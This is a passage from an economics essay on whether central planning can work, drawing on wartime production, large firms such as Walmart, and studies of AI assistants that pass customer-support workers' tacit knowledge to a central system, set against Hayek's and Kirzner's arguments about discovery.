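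Manufacturers drew up bills of materials listing how much metal went into each product, and the agencies used these to work out their requests. Suppose the navy wants 100 ships that take 3,000 tons of steel each, and the Board can meet only 80 per cent of all requests. The navy gets 240,000 tons instead of 300,000. It decides for itself whether to build 80 ships or more of a smaller type, and passes the steel to its shipyards, which pass some to their subcontractors. The Board needs to know the total steel supply and how urgent each agency's programme is, but not which ship the navy can best do without.

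Time magazine contrasted this with the previous scheme, under which every producer applied for materials separately and which had bogged down in red tape. The new plan worked much better, but it cannot explain America's huge output of arms. American war production peaked in December 1943, and on the curve that Harrison fitted to the monthly figures, it had already reached nearly nine tenths of its peak when the plan came fully into force. He also found that output in the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union rose along curves of similar shape, although only the Soviet Union had a command economy in peacetime.

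Civilians still gave up a good deal under the plan. Carmakers, for example, built almost no cars for private buyers from early 1942 until 1945. But factories kept their owners, their accounts and their suppliers for everything the plan didn't cover, and officials used prewar market prices as the starting point for price controls.

### Planning inside firms

In peacetime, too, much of a market economy runs on orders. The British economist Ronald Coase pointed out in 1937 that a workman moves from one department to another because his employer tells him to, not because relative prices have changed. Coase asked why firms exist if prices coordinate people so well, and answered that using a market has costs, such as finding out prices and negotiating a contract for every task. A firm grows until organising one more transaction internally would cost as much as leaving it to the market. He noted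 that the telephone and the telegraph tended to make firms larger by making it cheaper to direct people at a distance. On this account, the limit to central direction can move as technology improves.

Herbert Simon's *Organizations and Markets* (1991) imagines a visitor from Mars whose telescope shows firms as green areas and market transactions as red lines between them. The visitor would see so much green that it might ask why people call this a market economy rather than an "organizational economy". Simon thought economists had neglected how organisations coordinate so much activity. Their methods include authority and identification, in which employees adopt the organisation's aims as their own. Identification eases the incentive problem because people who want the firm to succeed have less reason to mislead it.

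*Simon on Hierarchy* (Foss, 2006) objected to Simon's habit of ranking organisations above markets. Simon's picture of the economy seen from Mars, with firms as green areas and market transactions as red lines, doesn't really support such a ranking. A firm that lets its branch managers decide everything is just as green as one that decides everything at head office. *Some Ruminations from Mars on Organizations and Informal Jobs* (Conversable Economist, 2020) notes that the green areas are much less prominent in poor countries. Where households are nearly self-sufficient, the visitor would also see fewer red lines, so large firms and dense markets seem to develop together.

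Mrs Fields Cookies, an American chain, shows how much a head office can decide. It aimed to sell fresh cookies with few managers and little waste. It owned all 350 of its shops in 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mrs. Fields Shares a Recipe*. Its computer system linked the founder, Debbi Fields, with every shop and calculated hourly sales goals (Los Angeles Times, 1987). According to a 1987 article in *Inc.* magazine, the shop manager typed in each morning what sort of day it was, such as a school holiday. The program looked up similar recent days, worked out how many cookies to bake each hour, and revised its advice as sales came in. Fields also made surprise visits to taste the cookies, which the system could not do.

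By the late 1980s the chain had 425 shops and annual sales of more than $87 million, according to the University of New Hampshire's *Debbi Fields*. In 1993 it gave its lenders nearly 80 per cent of the company in return for $46 million of debt relief. The Los Angeles Times' *Creditors Put Bite on Mrs. Fields Cookies* (1993) blamed heavy debt and falling sales in a recession. This does not show that the baking schedules were wrong, because predicting Tuesday's customers from last Tuesday's does not determine how many shops to open with borrowed money.

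Walmart did something similar on a far larger scale to keep shelves full at low cost. In 1987 it completed a private satellite network that carried sales data from its shops to its headquarters in Bentonville, Arkansas. From the early 1990s its Retail Link system let suppliers see each shop's sales and stock of each of their products. A nappy manufacturer could then plan its deliveries without waiting for orders. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that such data can overturn the local shopkeeper's advantage in knowing what customers like. However, Retail Link also moved decisions from headquarters to suppliers such as the nappy manufacturer, which knew more than Walmart about making nappies.

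In *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019), Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski argue that Walmart already practises economic planning on the scale of a country. Its warehouses do not sell goods to its shops, and its departments do not bid against each other for lorries. Phillips and Rozworski conclude that large-scale planning is plainly feasible, and that the real dispute is about who plans and for whose benefit. They contrast Walmart with Sears, a rival retailer that its chairman split into dozens of units competing for resources. The units fought one another and Sears went bankrupt in 2018, though it had also spent too little on its shops for years.

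Critics reply that Walmart plans inside a market. About three quarters of its revenue goes to pay for the goods it sells, so comparing its revenue with a country's national output greatly exaggerates how much it plans. Other firms design those goods and work out how to make them. Walmart can compare these suppliers' prices, see what rivals charge, and tell from its accounts when a plan has failed. Its methods worked poorly in Germany, where it lost around $1 billion before selling its shops in 2006. German shoppers could still buy groceries because other chains were already serving them.

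The American economist Murray Rothbard took this reply further in 1962. He argued that if one firm bought up everybody who made or used a certain machine, the machine would have no market price, and the firm would face Mises's problem on a small scale. Shadow prices weaken this argument, but it still shows why Walmart is only a partial test of central planning. Walmart's record is strong evidence that a centre can collect dispersed facts from thousands of places every day, but very weak evidence that a centre can do without prices, because Walmart has always had market prices to use.

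### What the successes had in common

Most of these programmes had a narrow aim and a measurable result, but those are not enough on their own. In 1959 the leaders of the Ryazan region promised to triple its meat deliveries to the state within a year. Moscow wanted a lasting increase in meat but measured one year's deliveries, and the leaders reported success after slaughtering dairy cows and breeding stock and buying animals from other regions. Deliveries collapsed in 1960, and the regional party leader killed himself.

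It is much harder to fake a nuclear explosion or a satellite that foreigners can hear on the radio. Weapons were easier to fake than these but harder than civilian goods. Harrison notes that Soviet military inspectors could reject bad products, a power few civilian customers had. Managers at the Chelyabinsk tank factory still lied about monthly output in 1943, but the tanks did arrive, about two weeks late. A measurable result helps most when it is what the planner wants and the recipient can reject it.

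A first claim on inputs is valuable only if few people have one. In 1941 and 1942, American military buyers gave top priority to so many orders that steel mills could no longer use the rating to decide what to make first. Officials then created even higher ratings. The Controlled Materials Plan solved this problem because allotments, unlike ratings, had to add up to the available metal.

The Soviet attempt to land on the Moon had a narrow aim and an obvious measure of success, and many of the people who had launched Sputnik worked on it. But the government approved it only in 1964, three years after the Americans had committed to a landing, and divided lunar work between rival design bureaus. The designers were short of money and time, so they did not build a stand to test the rocket's complete first stage, which had 30 engines. All four launches between 1969 and 1972 failed.

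The missing test stand also shows the value of reserves. Shalizi points out that an economy that efficiently devotes everything to current needs has nothing left for developing new things, since development always involves dead ends. The atomic programme had the resources to absorb dead ends, which the Moon programme lacked. Soviet war production continued in 1942 without reserves in the ordinary sense, but only by using up the economy's stocks, its machinery and its people's health, which no country can do for long.

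Engineers at the plants needed some freedom, though more over methods than products. In late 1941 a manager in Chelyabinsk had to install a heavy press for making tank turrets, a job that took four to six months in peacetime. At a meeting of the plant's managers, one proposed putting up camp beds and working without a break. They agreed on 17 days and finished within a fortnight. Moscow had set the aim, and people who knew the plant worked out how to meet it.

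In Germany, the freedom extended to the product. The army and air force kept asking for improvements and special versions, and skilled craftsmen were proud to supply them. At the start of 1944, German factories were making 42 types of aircraft, compared with 18 in the Soviet Union. Each change interrupted production, and output per worker in the German arms industry fell by about a quarter between 1939 and 1941. Soviet officials had stopped their own engineers from making such changes before the war, partly because a pin from one factory might not fit a socket from another. Suppressing changes worked when a robust weapon was good enough, but it is a poor way to run an industry that depends on constant improvement.

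Finally, many of these planners could copy designs or prices from outside. Soviet spies had obtained the design of an American bomb, and Beria insisted on building it first even though his physicists thought they could design a better one. Korolev's engineers began by copying a German rocket. Copying a design shortens the search for what works, but somebody still has to make the parts. From the early 1970s the Soviet Union based its main line of mainframe computers on IBM's, but the Soviet machines remained much less reliable than the originals. Copying cannot have been essential either, since the Soviet Union had no foreign satellite to copy when it launched Sputnik in 1957.

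### A few goals at high cost

Priority works partly because it lets a planner ignore some of what he doesn't know. To allocate steel well, he has to know what each tonne would be worth in tanks, ploughs, pipes and bridges. If tanks always come first, he needs to know only how much steel the tank factories can use. This works until the lack of ploughs and pipes starts to hold up tank production, as it did in 1942, when steel and fuel output had fallen so far that arms factories were in danger of stopping. He then has to compare uses again, as he also does when he has many goals that compete for the same steel.

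The state programmes therefore show that a centre can reach a few goals at high cost, not that it can allocate everything well. Harrison judges that the Soviet economy was not a success by the standards of productivity and welfare, but that mobilisation let the country "punch above its economic weight" for half a century. Firms such as Walmart come closer to allocating many things well, but they have outside prices to guide them and competitors to take over when they fail.

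This boundary can move. Shalizi doubts that anyone can plan a whole economy, but he accepts that mathematical planning works with good data, a clear objective and a limited enough problem, and that larger problems will become manageable as computing power grows. Soviet leaders had unusually good data and an unusually clear objective when they planned tank production, but Harrison argues that they drew the wrong lessons from the war. They remained committed to mass production for national goals when their citizens wanted variety and quality, and the generation that had risen during the war stayed in power into the 1980s.

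## Can AI bring local and tacit knowledge to a centre?

Walmart's head office knew what each shop had sold, but a shop manager could still know things the tills didn't record, such as why regular customers had stopped buying something. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect advanced AI to remove much of this local advantage, and firms to then move decisions from local managers to headquarters. Their reasons are that AI can codify knowledge that used to stay in people's heads, and that it lets headquarters take in and use far more information than human managers could.

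### Who should own the ovens?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig make their argument with a mathematical model of ownership, because whoever owns an asset can decide how to use it. In the simplest version, two café managers work with one headquarters. Each manager can put effort into learning what local customers like, but nobody can specify that effort in a contract, so his reward is whatever share of the extra income he can bargain for afterwards. If he owns his café's ovens, he can bargain harder because he could carry on alone. If headquarters owns them, he loses that option, but headquarters can run the two cafés together, which may make his effort worth more.

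Two numbers describe this trade-off:

- λ is the gain from coordination. It is how many times more a manager's extra effort is worth when headquarters directs both cafés than when it works with his café alone. If λ is 1, there is no gain.
- α is what a manager can achieve alone. It is the value of his extra effort without headquarters, as a share of its value with headquarters, and it lies between 0 and 1.

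The parties divide the income by the Shapley value, which pays each party the average of what it adds across all six orders in which the three could join the business. The managers cannot do business with each other until headquarters has joined, so a manager is effectively on his own in the three orders where he joins before headquarters. In one order he joins after headquarters but before the other manager, and in two he joins last. What he adds by joining last is the same whoever owns the ovens, so only the other four orders matter for the comparison.

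Suppose an extra week of effort is worth £600 with headquarters and α is 0.2, so a manager working alone would get £120 from it. If he owns his ovens, those four orders bring him a sixth of £600 plus half of £120, or £160. If headquarters owns all the ovens, he has nothing to work with alone, and he gets a sixth of £600 × λ, or £100 × λ. Central ownership gives him more reason to make the effort if λ is above 1.6. For any α, the condition is λ > 1 + 3α.

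Headquarters also has to invest, and owning the ovens never weakens its incentive to do so. Central ownership therefore produces more in total whenever λ exceeds 1 + 3α, and it may do so at a lower λ if headquarters' own effort matters enough.

A real chain has more than two cafés, and its headquarters may be unable to follow them all. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore extend the model to N managers, with a headquarters that can process information about only K of their cafés. If the cafés are alike, central ownership is better whenever:

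λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With ten cafés and an α of 0.2, the second bracket is 1 + 0.2 × 11/9, or about 1.24, and the threshold depends heavily on K:

| Cafés that headquarters can process (K) | λ has to exceed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1.24 |

If headquarters can follow only two of the ten cafés, central ownership is sure to be better only when coordination makes effort worth more than six times as much. If it can follow all ten, a gain of about a quarter is enough. The figure for two cafés is probably too high, because it assumes that headquarters is of little use to a café it owns but cannot follow, whereas a sensible headquarters would let that café's manager run it.

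### Knowledge as something to hand over

So far headquarters has acquired the manager's knowledge along with his ovens. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also consider the opposite case, taken from Hayek, in which only the manager can own his local knowledge and his ovens are useless without it. If headquarters owned the ovens, it would gain nothing, because it would still need him to make them useful, and he would lose the option of carrying on alone. So it is better for the managers to own the ovens, however large λ is.

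The case for centralisation therefore depends on whether knowledge can be transferred. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume that advanced AI makes it "alienable", meaning its holder can transfer it to another owner. Headquarters then gets both the ovens and the knowledge, and the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig work out what would follow if knowledge became transferable, but they don't show that it will, and they don't estimate λ or α for any actual firm.

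They do point to trends that fit their prediction. The market share of the four largest American retailers rose from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent, and firms that invest heavily in information technology tend to grow larger. But a large chain can leave many decisions to its shop managers, and most of this growth happened before software could capture tacit skills. Studies of people at work are a better test of the assumption.

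### What an assistant learned from good workers

Polanyi summed up tacit knowledge in the phrase "we can know more than we can tell". Such knowledge is an obstacle to automation because a programmer can't write instructions for a skill that nobody can describe. Economists call this Polanyi's paradox. Machine learning avoids the need for a description by finding patterns in examples of the skill.

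*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studies what happened when a large software company gave its customer-support agents an AI assistant. The agents, most of them in the Philippines, answered small American businesses' questions by text chat. An AI firm had built the assistant by further training a version of GPT, OpenAI's language model, on the company's past chats. The training data included each chat's outcome and duration, and whether the agent was one of the company's best. During live chats the assistant suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore.

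Agents got the assistant at different times, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, partly because only two people ran the training. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could compare agents who had it with agents who did not, using 3 million chats by 5,172 agents. With the assistant, agents resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average. The least skilled fifth resolved 36 per cent more, while the most skilled fifth resolved no more than before and the quality of their work fell slightly.

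New agents gained most. With the assistant, agents with two months' experience did as well as unassisted agents with more than six months' experience. Less skilled agents also began to write more like skilled ones. When the assistant broke down, its users still did better than before they got it, which suggests that they had learned from it. Managers decided who received the assistant first, so this was not a true experiment, but the results were similar for 22 agents who had tried it in an earlier pilot.

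The best agents did things that are hard to put in a manual, such as asking more questions before deciding what was wrong. The assistant passed on some of these habits although nobody had written them down. This is good evidence that tacit knowledge can reach a centre, at least when the work consists of text that the company already stores and the result is known within the hour. It is weaker evidence that decisions will also move to the centre, because the agents still made the final decisions and followed only 38 per cent of the suggestions.

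*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found smaller benefits in a randomised experiment that the Chinese online retailer Alibaba ran in early 2024. About half of the 5,940 support agents, all with less than a year in the job, received an assistant that Alibaba had trained on past chats, orders and customer details. These agents identified the customer's problem 8 per cent faster, and their ratings rose by 0.04 on a five-point scale. But their customers were just as likely as other agents' customers to come back with the same problem within three days, which 38 per cent of all customers did.

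Ni and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the company's rules, which still limited what agents could offer. An agent who understands the problem sooner may not have the authority to solve it. The result therefore doesn't show that the assistant failed to learn what good agents knew.

The effects again differed by skill. Ratings rose by about 0.8 for the fifth of agents with the lowest earlier ratings and fell by about 0.3 for the highest-rated fifth, whose customers also came back slightly more often. These figures are less reliable than the overall result, partly because agents who have just had a bad month tend to improve with or without help. The effects for the five groups also average about 0.16, counting one insignificant effect as zero, which is hard to reconcile with an overall rise of 0.04 unless the groups had very different weights.

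If the best agents really did get worse, it was probably because the assistant disrupted their routine. They spent more time away in other chats and answered more slowly, while the assistant's diagnoses seem to have been no worse for them than for other agents.

The same experiment indicates how large K would have to be. Its 2.56 million chats, at about 23 messages each, contained nearly 60 million messages. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite language models that can take in up to a million tokens, or word fragments, at once. Even at ten tokens a message, such a model could take in only about 4,400 chats, less than 0.2 per cent of those that a minority of one company's support staff handled in four weeks. Software can search or summarise the rest, but a search has to start from a question, and a summary leaves out particulars, which was Hayek's complaint about statistics.

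### Driving, and cases that hardly ever happen

Driving used to be a standard example of a tacit skill. Polanyi wrote that a driver's skill "cannot be replaced by a thorough schooling in the theory of the motorcar". Cosmos Institute quotes the remark in its essay against AI planning and admits that cars now drive themselves. Polanyi's point about theory still holds, because developers relied heavily on data from cars on real roads. A machine could therefore learn the skill without any driver explaining it.

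The essay replies that driving is mostly a matter of seeing things and moving in response, with few possible actions, whereas business depends on what other people mean and intend. That distinction is fair, but customer support also involves working out what people mean, and software learned part of that. Driving is also limited as evidence for central control, because a company can train driving software centrally and copy it into every car, but each car still has to watch its own road and steer itself.

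Rare situations are harder for AI systems to learn from because they leave few examples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that people still handle them better than AI does, and that in fields such as radiology mistakes matter most in these cases. They expect the human advantage to shrink as AI systems gather more data and learn to generalise from fewer examples.

However, a case that is rare for one person may be common for an organisation. A problem that each support agent meets once a year comes up 5,000 times a year among 5,000 agents. This may be why Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the assistant helped most with relatively rare problems, which agents had little practice with. A centre can know more about such problems than anyone on the spot, which Hayek did not allow for. Detecting payment fraud is similar, since some patterns appear only across millions of transactions.

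Pooling works only if the cases resemble each other. When the support assistant had too little relevant data, it offered no suggestion and the agent had to manage alone. If a steel sheet cracks in one customer's old press, there may be no similar case elsewhere to learn from.

### The bank manager's suspicion

Cosmos Institute offers a harder case than driving. A business owner asks his bank manager for more time to repay a loan, and she senses that something is wrong from his posture, the rhythm of his speech and how this meeting differs from earlier ones. She couldn't list these cues or say how much each one counted.

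A model trained on video and sound might detect the same cues. According to the essay, however, the manager's judgement also depends on taking part. Her questions and tone affect how he behaves. She knows the town and what it is like to run a business there, and her reputation will suffer if she is wrong. She also has to weigh the bank's money against a long relationship, with no single score to maximise.

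An AI that talked to clients would take part too, since it would choose its own questions and see how people reacted, and training could penalise it for bad loans. The essay considers this reply and answers that the system would still lack the tension that makes the manager so attentive. But the bank needs to know which loans will fail, which may not require a copy of her experience. It could test this by having the manager and a model each make predictions about the same borrowers. Cosmos Institute reports no such test. Without one, her personal stake explains why she pays attention, but not why a system with no stake would miss what she notices. She may also misjudge a borrower, since an honest man who is frightened of banks can look shifty.

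The essay's argument about data is stronger. Somebody has to decide what the bank records, and that person may include the transcript, the accounts and the outcome of the loan but leave out the handshake and the pauses. Any model trained on these records reflects that person's judgement about what matters. The records are also incomplete because a bank finds out whether someone repays only if it lends to them. If its managers have always turned away people who seemed nervous, its records cannot show whether nervous people repay.

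Collecting more data helps with part of this. A video keeps the pauses even if nobody thought they mattered at the time, and a bank could make a few loans it would normally refuse to see whether they are repaid. But somebody still has to decide what counts as success. Alibaba's headquarters would have concluded that the assistant worked if it had looked only at customer ratings, and that it did nothing if it had looked only at repeat contacts. Soviet planners made a similar mistake when they judged chandeliers by weight.

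People on the spot overlook things too, but a thousand bank managers will overlook different things, and one may notice what the others missed. A single central system can make the same omission in every branch, and then nobody in the organisation has a different view to compare it with.

### Is the obstacle in the nature of knowledge?

In July 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines used Hayek's argument against its competitors in *The Future Worth Building Is Human*. It argues that central planning failed because productive knowledge is "tacit, local, fleeting, and held privately", not simply because planners lacked intelligence. The company thinks anyone who tries to gather such knowledge into one central AI will face the same problem. It makes exceptions for chess and mathematics, where the goal is fixed and easy to state and no facts are hidden.

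The economist who blogs as DBx (2026) quoted the statement approvingly and added that AI can no more replace markets than an abacus can. That comparison suits a program that solves a planner's equations, but not the support assistant, which learned skills that nobody had entered into it.

Thinking Machines' four adjectives describe different obstacles. The support study is direct evidence against treating tacit knowledge as out of reach. Local knowledge is often easy to send once somebody has recorded it. Fleeting or privately held knowledge is harder to centralise, because recording it does not keep it up to date or give its owner a reason to share it. Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in its argument, since it makes tools that let customers adapt AI models. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but the company offers little evidence for it beyond examples such as Toyota, which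 brought skilled craftsmen back to its production lines in 2014.

Some economists treat these obstacles as one. Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, argues that AI can gather information but has no access to "contextual knowledge". He takes this term from the economist Lynne Kiesling, whose definition covers tacit knowledge, unspoken knowledge and knowledge that exists only within a particular action or exchange. If contextual knowledge includes whatever arises only in a market, then almost by definition a planner's AI cannot have it. But tacit knowledge doesn't depend on a market in this way, and the support assistant acquired some of it from stored chats.

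*The Algorithmic Calculation Problem*, a 2026 preprint, raises a more specific objection about opportunity cost, which is what a resource would have been worth in its best alternative use. Language models learn from records of work that markets have already coordinated, and according to the preprint only competitive bidding reveals what the alternatives were worth. The support chats, for example, show how a good agent deals with a failed login, but not whether she would be more useful in a hospital. Bidding is not the only possible source of opportunity costs, because a linear program can calculate them as shadow prices. But the program needs figures for every other use of her time, and collecting more support chats would not provide them.

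### Knowledge can also move outwards

The support assistant collected knowledge from the best workers and gave it to the newest ones. It could strengthen people at the edge of an organisation as well as its centre. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on the ownership model, Goldfarb argues that AI might weaken headquarters for this reason. A café chain's head office has its own tacit knowledge about marketing and supply chains, while much of what local managers do is already in the franchise manual. If AI makes the head office's knowledge transferable, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock without joining a chain.

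In the ownership model, this is a rise in α, the share of value that a manager can achieve alone. With ten cafés and a headquarters that can process all of them, increasing α from 0.2 to 0.8 raises the threshold for λ from 1.24 to about 1.98. Goldfarb also points out that online marketplaces such as Amazon's provide logistics and payments to thousands of sellers who make their own business decisions. If independent cafés could get the benefits of coordination this way, λ, the extra gain from having headquarters in charge, would be closer to 1.

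Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that headquarters' knowledge may spread outwards, but they expect central control to work better wherever parts of a business depend heavily on each other. Their formula only partly supports this. Even if α rises to 1, a headquarters that can process all ten cafés needs a λ of no more than about 2.2, but the formula can't show whether real businesses reach that level. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of one firm justifies sweeping conclusions about Hayek and socialism, and the model leaves out much that a national planner would need, including prices from outside.

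His argument depends on who controls the AI. A restaurant owner who can choose between several competing models is in a stronger position than the support agents, whose employer paid for the assistant and could have taken it away. An organisation can leave daily decisions to its staff and still become more centralised if they come to depend on a tool they don't control.

The economist Daron Acemoglu thinks central control would be a mistake even if AI could supply the knowledge. In a 2023 article for Project Syndicate, he pointed to the famine of the early 1930s, which by his figure killed five million Ukrainians. In his view, Stalin had enough information and used it to take as much grain as possible from the region. This is a serious objection to giving anyone such power, since knowing more can help a planner take more, but it concerns the planner's aims and leaves open whether he could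 learn what he needed to know.

Acemoglu relied on Hayek's remark that the relevant knowledge "cannot enter into statistics", and inferred that even an all-powerful language model could not deal with it. The support study makes this inference doubtful, because a model trained on individual chats can learn from the differences that statistics leave out.

Acemoglu was also concerned that AI companies themselves centralise information, so a large share of humanity may come to rely on the same model. He wanted regulation to prevent this. If people in different places adopt the same answers, they may stop developing their own, which would leave less local knowledge for a centre or anyone else to use.

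### What sensors and models can capture

Some of the local knowledge that economists cite against planners is now easy for a centre to collect. With a cheap electronic tag on each of the storekeeper's forty spare valves, headquarters could track them without her writing anything down. The furnace hand's skill is harder to capture but probably learnable. If a camera films the melt and a laboratory tests each batch of steel, software can learn to connect the melt's colour with the test result without the furnace hand having to explain what he sees.

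This is possible when the relevant circumstances leave a trace that a sensor can record, and when somebody finds out fairly soon, and in enough cases, whether the judgement was right. Support chats meet both conditions. Business loans meet the second poorly, because they can take years to fail and most never do.

What sensors and models can't capture also changes over time. In 2025 Brynjolfsson and Hitzig thought that people were still better at folding laundry and reading faces, but those were limits of the machines available then. How much a planner can know therefore depends partly on how many sensors there are and where they are, which is a matter of cost as much as of principle.

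### What people have reason to keep back

A sensor records what people do, which may be less than they could do. Some Soviet factory directors held back output to keep their next target low. A camera on the factory floor would not have exposed this or removed their reason for doing it.

AI that learns from the best workers can create a similar incentive. If a support agent finds a better way to calm angry customers, the AI may learn it from her chats and suggest it to everyone else, so that she no longer stands out. The company stores her chats, so she can hardly hide the method while using it, but she can stop looking for new ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that top agents followed the AI assistant's suggestions more often over time, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their work. They warn that later versions of the assistant may be worse at solving new problems if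 the best agents contribute fewer ideas, and they ask whether employers should pay workers for the data.

Payment could help, but the employer would have to work out which worker's chats had improved the system and by how much. The café manager has the same problem, because he can no longer bargain with what he learns once headquarters owns it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this could give people less reason to develop their skills. In their model, a large enough λ makes up for the lost bargaining power, but that works only if the manager receives his share of the gain.

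Firms may hold back knowledge from an AI supplier in the same way. Thinking Machines argues that a company selling one model to everyone gains by absorbing what makes each customer distinct. A manufacturer that believes this will keep its best methods out of the system, as it would with any supplier that also sold to its rivals.

### What is out of date on arrival

Facts can now reach headquarters almost immediately, as when a tracking device reports that a lorry is free. A language model can also look up current facts without further training, so it can use a stock list that changes every hour.

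Skills go out of date in a different way, when new problems arise. Suppose a software update introduces a new fault. The support assistant has learned from thousands of old chats, but none contains the solution, and its usual advice may make things worse. At the company that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, managers explained new faults and changes in tax rules to support agents at weekly meetings. Training the assistant more often would shorten the delay before it learns about such changes, which is why Thinking Machines wants customers to be able to keep training their own models. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig likewise expect local decisions to keep an advantage in times of turbulence and innovation.

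Even continuous training requires data. The first agent to meet Monday's fault has to find a solution by trying things with the customer, and headquarters has nothing to collect until she succeeds.

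## What of knowledge that exists only once someone has acted?

Hayek's strongest argument against planning concerns facts that nobody knows are missing. A support agent who meets a new software fault, by contrast, knows she has a problem to solve. In *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, a lecture he first gave in German in 1968, Hayek (2002) described competition as a way of finding facts that would otherwise stay unknown, or at least unused. If people already had these facts, he said, competition would be a very wasteful way of adjusting to them, just as it would be absurd to hold a race if everyone knew who would win.

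Hayek argued that buyers and sellers have to find out even which things are worth making. In his view, much of a person's useful knowledge is an ability to spot certain opportunities, which they can use only when they can see from prices what people want. They couldn't list this knowledge for a government agency in advance.

Hayek conceded that a market produces less than people could if all the knowledge "that anyone possessed or could acquire" were in one place and entered into a computer. He thought it unfair to judge markets by that standard because no known method could reach it, but that reason holds only as long as no such method is known. He also conceded that nobody can measure how well competition finds unknown facts, since this would take a list of everything there was to find. He thought the only possible test was whether societies that use competition do better than others, and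 that history showed emphatically that they do. But those societies also gave managers different incentives, so their success can't show how much was due to discovery.

### Noticing what nobody was looking for

Israel Kirzner, an American economist who studied under Mises, tried to explain how people make such discoveries. Kirzner (1997) distinguishes discovery from deliberate search. Someone who has lost a phone number knows what is missing and can decide how long to spend looking. People can't deliberately search for something they have no inkling of, so they have to notice it. Kirzner calls the readiness to notice such things "alertness".

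In one of his stories, which Cosmos Institute retells, a mother buys a five-dollar toy that calms her teething child. She then sees that it is a plastic container of marbles, which she could have made in her kitchen for less than a dollar. She already had all the facts but had not thought to act on them.

The simplest case of alertness is noticing that the same thing sells at two prices. Kirzner (2008), in *The Alert and Creative Entrepreneur*, argued that bold inventors do something similar when they see that they can buy parts at today's prices and later sell them for more as a product that nobody has yet made. He said his work did not explain how to become alert, but he thought the prospect of profit encourages alertness and the fear of confiscation discourages it. If he is right, this is partly an incentive problem.

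Software already notices price differences much faster than people do. The marbles would not be hard for an AI either, since a language model given a list of what is in the kitchen could suggest many homemade toys. Predicting how people will respond to something they have never used is much harder.

### What happened with the Walkman

The usual example is Sony's Walkman, a portable cassette player that couldn't record. In Cosmos Institute's version, Sony's surveys consistently found no demand for one, but co-founder Akio Morita launched it anyway.

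The surveys may never have happened. Pocket Calculator Show, a hobby site, says that Sony did no market research, and cites an interview Morita gave to Playboy in 1982. Commoncog's *The Sony Walkman* quotes Morita's autobiography, in which he wrote that Sony preferred to lead the public with new products rather than ask people what they wanted. The doubts came from Sony's engineers and, according to AFP's *Sony presses 'stop' on Walkman in Japan* (2010), from retailers. So the Walkman shows that experts misjudged consumers, but it is poor evidence that consumers didn't know what they would want.

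The idea also had an ordinary origin. Sony's other founder, Masaru Ibuka, liked to listen to music on long flights, but his stereo recorder was too heavy to carry everywhere. Engineers removed the recording circuit from the Pressman, a small recorder for journalists, and added a stereo amplifier. Kristensen reports that Morita tried the prototype with his golf partner and then suggested replacing the record button with one that let two listeners talk to each other. According to Sony Insider, Morita told a team of mostly young staff in February 1979 that the player would be a hit with people who wanted music all day.

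The Walkman went on sale in Japan on 1 July 1979 for 33,000 yen, or about $150, according to Scientific American's *Happy birthday, Walkman! You don't sound a day over 30* (2009). Commoncog says Sony sold only about 3,000 in the first month but had sold out the first batch of 30,000 by the end of August. Time reports that Sony had expected to sell about 5,000 a month and sold over 50,000 in the first two months. Sony had shipped 5.5 million by October 1982, according to *Walkman Story*.

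If Commoncog's figures are right, anyone who judged the product by its first month would have dropped it. Sony also learned things from the launch that it had not learned from the golf game. Later models lacked the talk button and the second headphone socket, which suggests that users cared less about listening together than Morita had expected.

### Could anyone have known beforehand?

Set out in steps, the argument from discovery runs:

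1. A good plan depends partly on facts that nobody knows until somebody tries something.
2. Nobody can work these facts out beforehand, however much data and computing power they have.
3. Only private owners who compete for profit will carry out the trials that reveal them.
4. So a planner who abolishes markets will lack facts that a good plan needs.

The Walkman supports the claim that such facts matter, but perhaps someone could have worked them out. Two years before the launch, the German inventor Andreas Pavel had filed patents for a wearable stereo he called the Stereobelt. When he later sued Sony, British courts held that a portable stereo was a straightforward development of existing products. If Pavel and Ibuka both thought of it, a machine that searched possible changes to existing products might have found it too, though the machine would still have had to predict whether people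 would buy one.

Part of the answer may have existed already. Perhaps a student in Tokyo in 1978 would have wanted a Walkman as soon as she tried one, much as a sugar lump is soluble before anyone puts it in water. A planner who knew enough about her could then have predicted her choice, even though she could not have reported it in a survey. Kirzner called the question of whether entrepreneurs find opportunities or create them "almost-metaphysical" and set it aside. The question matters to a planner because indirect evidence can reveal a hidden fact only if that fact is already settled.

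Some of the demand was probably unsettled. Whether a student felt foolish wearing headphones in the street depended on how many other people wore them, which in turn depended on Sony's advertising and on who bought first. In 2006 the sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published an experiment on this sort of effect, in which more than 14,000 people could listen to and download 48 unfamiliar songs. Some chose without seeing others' choices, while the rest were randomly divided into eight groups and saw how often their own group had downloaded each song. One song that ranked 26th among people choosing alone came first in one group and 40th in another.

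The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, so a good forecaster could have ruled out some songs as winners. But a forecaster who knew only the songs and listeners' general tastes would have made the same forecast for all eight groups, and so could not have predicted a different winner for each. The claim that nobody can work out such facts beforehand is therefore too strong for tastes people already have, but much more plausible when each person's choice depends on what others happen to do first.

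### Could a planning body run the trials?

Hayek compared competition to science, and the comparison weakens the claim that only markets can make discoveries. Scientists find new facts without selling them, and public bodies pay for many of their experiments. Hayek answered that science looks for general facts, whose value can be confirmed over a long time, whereas the facts that competition reveals are often useful only briefly. That is a good reason for a planning body to decide quickly, but it doesn't show that the body can't run trials. The Walkman came about because Sony's chairman overruled his staff. Sony needed customers to show that he was right, but a state firm could have put the same machine in shops.

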